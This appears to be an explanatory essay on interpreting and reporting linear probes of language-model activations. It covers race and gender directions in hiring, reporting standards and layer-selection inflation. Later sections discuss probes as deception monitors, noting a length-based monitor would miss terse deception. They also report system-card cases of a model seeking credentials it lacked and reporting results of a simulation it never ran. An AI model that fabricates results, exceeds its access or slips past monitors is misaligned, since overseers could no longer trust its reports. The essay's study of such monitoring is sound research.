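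h′ = h − (h·u − b)u

where *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along *u*. If the averages are 4 and 2, the edit moves every activation to 3. Removing the direction completely would move them all to 0, and in early tests that stopped the Gemma-3 models from giving valid answers.

The researchers applied the edit at every layer and token, which reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. The edit also worked when the CV had no revealing name but listed an affiliation with a historically Black college or a mostly White one. That is encouraging because the directions came from different material with more explicit signals.

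General damage to the models probably does not explain most of these results. Scores on a broad knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 1.1 points in three of the models, but by 3.7 points in Gemma-3-12B. In settings without bias, average acceptance rates changed by no more than 1.8 points.

This is much stronger evidence about how a model treats social groups than a win rate, because it combines matched candidates with an intervention. It supports the claim that information along these directions contributed to the unequal interview rates. Besides race or gender, the directions may carry related information, such as class or the prestige of a college.

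The hiring decisions don't show that the models think more highly of Black candidates. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018), like the original WEAT study, found that European-American names were closer to pleasant words than African-American names were. Someone using that result to predict these hiring decisions would have got the direction wrong. The models in the two cases are very different, but the example shows why a test of associations can't replace a test of decisions.

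### Models as evidence of public attitudes

If models absorb attitudes from text, researchers could perhaps use them to study the people who wrote it. Tanaka, Sasano and Takeda (2024) tried a version of this in *Are Social Sentiments Inherent in LLMs?*, using models' answers instead of their activations. They asked five models questions such as whether Asian people in the US like Black people, used a program to score how positive each answer was, and compared the scores with opinion polls.

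| Type of group | Pairs compared | Correlation with polls, GPT-4 | Range over the five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 42 | 0.62 | 0.31 to 0.62 |
| Religion | 36 | 0.15 | 0.07 to 0.47 |
| Race or ethnicity | 12 | 0.52 | 0.16 to 0.56 |

All the correlations are positive, and those for nationality are quite strong. None of the race results is statistically significant, because there are so few pairs. As with the country comparisons, the other results are less certain than they look, because the 42 pairs involve only eight nationalities. If a model captures how people feel about Russia, several pairs will match the polls at once.

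These questions are also about what other people feel. A model can answer correctly because its training data included reports of similar polls, so accurate answers show that it knows public attitudes, but not whether it shares them. Such answers might be useful for filling gaps between surveys, but researchers would need to test them on attitudes for which no data had been published when the model was trained.

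A probe like Tang and colleagues' would be harder to use this way. It gives one score per country but doesn't identify whose opinion the score reflects, and an average over people who write web pages isn't an average over the public. Fine-tuning can also change scores without any change in public opinion. Left-wing ideologies, for example, scored 27 points lower in GPT-J-4chan than in GPT-J.

Embeddings trained on a known body of text are better suited to measuring the attitudes in that text. Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues (2022), in *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, argue that embeddings give valid and reliable estimates of bias in text and can detect attitudes that writers don't state openly. Even Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, who advise against using WEAT to measure bias in models, recommend it for studying human writing. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias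 from Corpus?* (2019) cautions that WEAT mixes openly stated attitudes with unspoken ones.

The attitudes expressed in a text may not match those of the public, because writers and readers can hold different views. *Are You What You Read?*, a preregistered study of attitudes to immigration, is designed to test whether word patterns in newspapers predict their readers' implicit attitudes.

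## How to report a probing result and its limits

A sound experiment can still mislead readers if the write-up claims more than the researchers tested. Joshi and colleagues rated claims as stronger than their evidence supported about as often in the body of papers (52.9%) as in abstracts (53.3%), so lack of space isn't the reason. Such claims were less common in applied papers, which mostly describe how well a tool performs, than in papers searching for the parts of a network behind a behaviour (35% against 64%), though the sample included only seven applied papers.

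### Matching the words to the evidence

| Wording | Evidence it needs | A result that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| "is decodable from" | A probe beats a stated baseline on held-out examples | On fresh examples, the probe does no better than the baseline |
| "is represented by" | The probe also beats text-only classifiers and an untrained copy of the model, and works where likely confounds no longer match the label | When the property and a confound separate, the probe follows the confound |
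| "is used in" | Editing the signal changes the output more than equally large edits to other directions do, and leaves unrelated abilities intact | A direction for something else has the same effect |
| "believes" | All of the above, plus consistency across negation and rewording, and effects on practical decisions | The signal reverses whenever the model switches roles, or decisions ignore it |
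| "was caused by training on" | Several models trained with the documents and several without them | The representation is as strong without the documents |
| "is biased against" | The model treats matched people worse when only their group differs | In realistic tests, treatment differs no more between groups than between names from the same group |

Some philosophers would also require evidence of use before saying "represented". "Encodes" is even less settled, since the checklist in Joshi and colleagues' paper treats it as a claim about association, but their coding scheme does not. Writers should define the word or choose another. Changing the verb is better than writing "may encode", which still leaves the reader with the idea of encoding.

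Marks and Tegmark's steering experiment supports a narrower claim than "LLaMA-2-13B believes that *carne* means meat." A report could say, "Adding a direction found using statements about cities moved LLaMA-2-13B's labels for false statements about Spanish vocabulary 85% of the way to those for true ones. A direction found using likely and unlikely text moved them 70% of the way, so the effect may not be specific to truth."

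A report might claim, "Models represent common facts linearly because they saw them often." Merullo and colleagues' results support a narrower claim: "Relations whose subjects and objects appeared together more often in the training data were more linear (r = 0.82). The researchers did not change the frequencies and retrain, so the variety of contexts could also explain the pattern."

A claim about groups, such as "Mistral is biased against Africans", could become "Probes trained on actions, emotions and numbers scored European countries above African ones in 65.6% of pairs. The researchers did not compare this with probes trained on shuffled labels, or test how Mistral treats people from either continent." The new version is longer and less striking, but readers can see from it which experiment to run next.

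### The steps proposed in *Dead Salmons*

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers begin by declaring their task. They should say which questions an explanation has to answer, which kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure error. For a truth probe, these might be whether statements about cities are true, linear probes, and the share of statements misclassified. The average error of an explanation *e* is then

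L(e) = average over questions *q* of D(correct answer to *q*, answer that *e* gives)

where *D* measures how far apart the two answers are. The lowest error that any allowed explanation can reach is the residual error. If even the best linear probe misclassifies 20% of the statements, a linear direction is an incomplete description of whatever the model does with them.

Researchers should also report uncertainty, for example by resampling the test statements or repeating the analysis with other random seeds and prompts. They then run the same analysis on null models and calculate

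p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the real score) / (B + 1)

where *B* is the number of null models. With 20 null models, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a probe predicted which prompts would derail a response. From layer 16 onward, it beat all 200 probes trained on shuffled labels, so p = 1/201 ≈ 0.005. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, peaked at 0.87. But a probe on a much smaller model, which had never produced these responses, reached 0.72 because the prompts differed in ambiguity. The gap between 0.87 and 0.72 is much more informative than the p-value.

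The choice of null can reverse a conclusion. When *Dead Salmons* tested sentiment probes on a trained BERT, every layer clearly beat guessing, but none differed significantly from 100 copies with random weights. In another test, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m. They achieved an R² of about 0.45 on the model's token vectors, before any layer had processed them. Passing those vectors through random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer, and the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. Someone who compared the probes only with guessing would have credited the layers with location information that was mostly in the token vectors.

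The last step is to state the scope of the claim and the explanations that remain open. *Dead Salmons* divides the ways an explanation can go wrong into four failure modes. The probing examples here come from earlier sections:

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Probing example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, the seed or the number of tests | A worthless probe, tested on 60 sentences at each of 12 layers, reaches 60% accuracy at one of them |
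| Misspecification | Even the best allowed explanation fits poorly | A linear probe for black and white Othello discs does worse than a summary that ignores captures |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | On affirmative statements, a probe for truth and a probe for matching cities with countries give the same answers |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The measurement answers a different question | A probe finds phrase boundaries in BERT's final activations, and someone concludes that BERT uses them there |

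More data of the same kind reduces estimation error but can't fix non-identifiability. Both explanations in the third row would fit a million more affirmative statements about cities, but a handful of negated statements could distinguish them. Until researchers have tested negated statements, they should report both explanations.

### What a reader needs to know

Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The score depends on the probe, the model, the model's training data and the probe's dataset, so it means little without a baseline and some idea of the best achievable score. To judge a probing study, a reader needs:

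- the exact model and checkpoint, since truth directions can change during fine-tuning
- the full prompts, including any text around the statement
- the layer and token, and how the researchers chose them
- the source of the labels, and what the researchers did about disputed ones
- the number of independent items, which can be far smaller than the number of comparisons (Tang and colleagues' 7,866 possible country pairs reuse 195 names)
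- every baseline, especially any that came close to the probe
- all the transfer results, including the failures
- the number of analyses tried, counting the layers, recipes, prompts and datasets that the researchers abandoned.

Belinkov doesn't think every study needs every control. For example, a study that claims only that a property can be decoded from activations doesn't need to edit them. But a study that leaves out a control should make a narrower claim.

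The final item is the easiest to leave out, and it can matter a great deal. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) tests whether models can locate a change that researchers have made to their activations. At one setting, a probe was right 83.1% of the time and the model's own answers only 37.7% of the time. The paper also reports that the model's answers were 89.6% accurate at the setting that suited them best, and that the researchers chose their main setting after looking at the results. These disclosures let readers discount the first comparison, which would otherwise look like strong evidence that the model can't report what its activations contain.

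### Choosing the best of 32 layers

Suppose a model has 32 layers, and a probe at any of them would classify 70% of statements correctly in the long run. Researchers test all 32 probes on the same 100 statements and report the best score. Each score has a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.0458

The highest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.07 standard errors above the mean. The expected score of the "best" layer is therefore

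0.70 + 2.07 × 0.0458 ≈ 0.79

On new statements, this probe would fall back to 70%. The extra 9 points came from picking the luckiest layer.

In practice, scores from different layers aren't independent, because probes at neighbouring layers tend to misclassify the same statements. If the scores of every pair of layers had a correlation of 0.8, the inflation would be multiplied by √(1 − 0.8) ≈ 0.45, which would reduce it to about 4 points. With 1,000 test statements instead of 100, it would be about 1.3 points.

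Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the layer on data outside the evaluation sets. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compared all 32 layers by cross-validation on the training data, which was split into five parts. For each layer, probes were trained on four parts and scored on the fifth, until each part had been scored once. The evaluation sets played no part in choosing the layer, so the choice couldn't inflate the scores on them.

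The measured inflation from choosing a layer or direction on the same data used to score it is often small. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) reports an inflation of 0.001 to 0.019 in accuracy across twelve layers. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) scores the best direction on the data used to choose it, then repeats the choice on one half of the data and the scoring on the other, and finds no substantial change. Picking the layer on the test set is not enough reason to dismiss a result, but a small test set and a narrow lead over the baseline are good reasons to worry.

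The choice of layer matters more when a probe has to work on new kinds of text. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, the largest drop from a change in style, 0.160, came from choosing one layer using only the textbook style. That figure is the most realistic because someone who deploys a probe on unfamiliar text won't have labels for choosing a new layer.

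Comparing layers is still worthwhile. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) found that in its less artificial tests on GPT-2 Small and BERT, the best layer beat the last one by 0.009 to 0.060 in AUROC. The best layer was often one of the first two, because the signal for bias came largely from particular words. A bias probe that works best in the earliest layers may therefore be detecting vocabulary, which is a reason for caution about writing that a model "is biased against" a group.

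### Writing the limitations

A useful limitations paragraph names particular alternatives and says which of them the researchers tested. Here is a specimen for an imaginary study, with invented numbers:

> We trained linear probes on 800 statements about cities, using one model and one prompt format. We used 200 further statements to choose layer 14 out of 32, and report results on another 500. The probe transferred to negated statements (AUROC 0.91) but not to arithmetic (0.56), and we did not check whether the model could do the arithmetic. Our dataset contains no common misconceptions, so the probe may track what most people assert instead of what is true. We also tried averaging over tokens, which scored lower. We did not edit any activations, so we do not know whether the model uses this signal. We can decode truth for simple statements about cities, but we have not shown that the model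 believes them.

Vague statements such as "probing has known limitations" and "further work is needed" are true of any probing study, so they don't help the reader judge the one being reported.

AI companies now include similar evidence in system cards, the documents they publish about the testing of new models. For its April 2026 card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a language model to describe activations in words. The card includes two warnings that are specific enough to be useful: the descriptions may contain invented details, and the early versions of the model that Anthropic analysed may not behave like the final one.

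Anthropic also supplemented some of its correlations with steering, which matters because a feature's causal effect can differ from what the correlation suggests. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active while the model searched for credentials it hadn't been given, but strengthening the feature mostly made the model refuse rather than encouraging the behaviour.

The card is less convincing when it treats consistent mentions of a concept in the descriptions, especially at several tokens, as solid evidence that the activations represent it. Descriptions of activations from the same passage aren't independent evidence, because the activations share a context and the describing model could make the same mistaken inference at each token.

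Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also states the limits of its analysis. All the activations came from an early snapshot, and the researchers looked at transcripts that monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so the findings can't show how common these patterns are in ordinary use.

Its wording is much stronger than these limits suggest. It says that the model "thinks" it is being evaluated, or "internally knows" that it made something up. In one case, the model reported the results of a simulation although it had no way to run code. Descriptions of its activations at that point included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". This is suggestive, but the describing model might have inferred this from signs in the activations that the conversation involved no tools. A more cautious sentence would be "Descriptions of an early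 snapshot's activations called the results fabricated at the point where the model reported them." To support "knows", Anthropic could check whether the descriptions change in a matched conversation where the model did run the simulation, and whether editing the signal in the original conversation makes the model admit that it didn't.

### When a probe fails

A probe with low accuracy may have failed to detect information that is there. According to Belinkov's review, some early researchers took low accuracy as a sign that the information was absent.

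*Before the Choice* (2026) reports a negative result well. It registered in advance the hypothesis that a probe could read information about an alternative the model did not choose. The test used 293 pairs of examples from 200 families, which met the planned sample size. The model passed a check that it could do the task, but the probe stayed near chance and far below a baseline that used the text and the model's choice. The paper recorded the hypothesis as not met and left two explanations open. Either the activations didn't make the information accessible under those conditions, or the probe couldn't read it. The paper also ruled out using the same test data to select new methods, because that would have allowed repeated attempts until one passed.

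A positive control can help decide between such explanations. Researchers could use the same pipeline to look for something they know is present, such as the topic of each statement. If the probe fails at that too, the fault probably lies in the pipeline. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study of emotion and audio that used physiological recordings, adds a further check. It made its instrument more sensitive to a known effect, and the effect of interest still didn't grow.

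That study also shows that passing these checks isn't enough. With only 30 trials per person, its analysis of individuals couldn't have detected any plausible effect. Tests of probes can also have too few examples. If a probe gets 52% of 60 balanced statements right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 65%, so the probe could still be detecting a useful signal. With 1,000 statements, the interval is 49% to 55%, and the researchers can rule out anything but a weak signal, though only for that probe.

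Researchers can also try a more flexible probe. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) defines a "probe gap" by comparing how well a concept can be read from an activation directly through the model's output step and after a small neural network has adjusted the activation. The paper interprets a large gap as evidence that the information is present in a non-linear form, but the network might only be rotating the activation into the format the output step uses, which a linear map could also do. Training an ordinary linear probe on the same activations would help distinguish the two cases.

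A researcher could report a failure like this: "A linear probe on the final token at layer 16 did not beat the text-only baseline on 1,000 statements. The same pipeline identified the topic of each statement, and the model answered most of the questions correctly. We did not test other tokens or non-linear probes." This is more useful than concluding that the model does not represent truth, which the experiment couldn't show.

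### How much rigour does a monitor need?

One could object that these requirements slow down useful work. Joshi and colleagues discuss a pragmatic approach, proposed by Neel Nanda and colleagues in 2025, that judges interpretability by its success on measurable tasks that stand in for a larger goal. Someone who wants to catch deceptive answers may not care whether a probe detects a belief, as long as it accurately predicts deception in the cases where it will be used.

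A probe's usefulness is a strong argument when the claim is about a monitor. If deceptive answers are usually longer, a probe that relies on length still catches them. A text classifier that works equally well is then a cheaper monitor, and its success doesn't undermine the claim. But usefulness doesn't support a claim about belief, so a company that justifies its probe this way shouldn't also say that the probe reveals what the model thinks.

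It is hard to know which cases the monitor will be used on. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would work there but fail on the real goal. For example, a probe that relies on length would fail once a model started to deceive people in few words. Short test prompts would have missed the reversal of the probe's scores in the conversation about chakras.

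The checks also take less work than the objection implies. *Dead Salmons* points out that many null models don't require retraining the language model, and that researchers can estimate uncertainty from activations they have already saved. It exempts exploratory work altogether, because such work is meant to generate hypotheses. So a researcher can try dozens of probes quickly and run the full set of controls only on the one or two results worth announcing.

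Even when a probe serves only as a practical monitor, its operators should report its false-alarm rate at the threshold they use, not just its AUROC, and measure that rate again whenever the model changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studied safety probes left unchanged after an update to the model they monitor. The probes often missed their target false-alarm rate. In a check with small neural-network probes, AUROC changed by less than 0.01 in all nine cases, so anyone watching only AUROC would have missed the problem. Resetting the threshold brought the false-alarm rate to within a factor of two of its target in every case.
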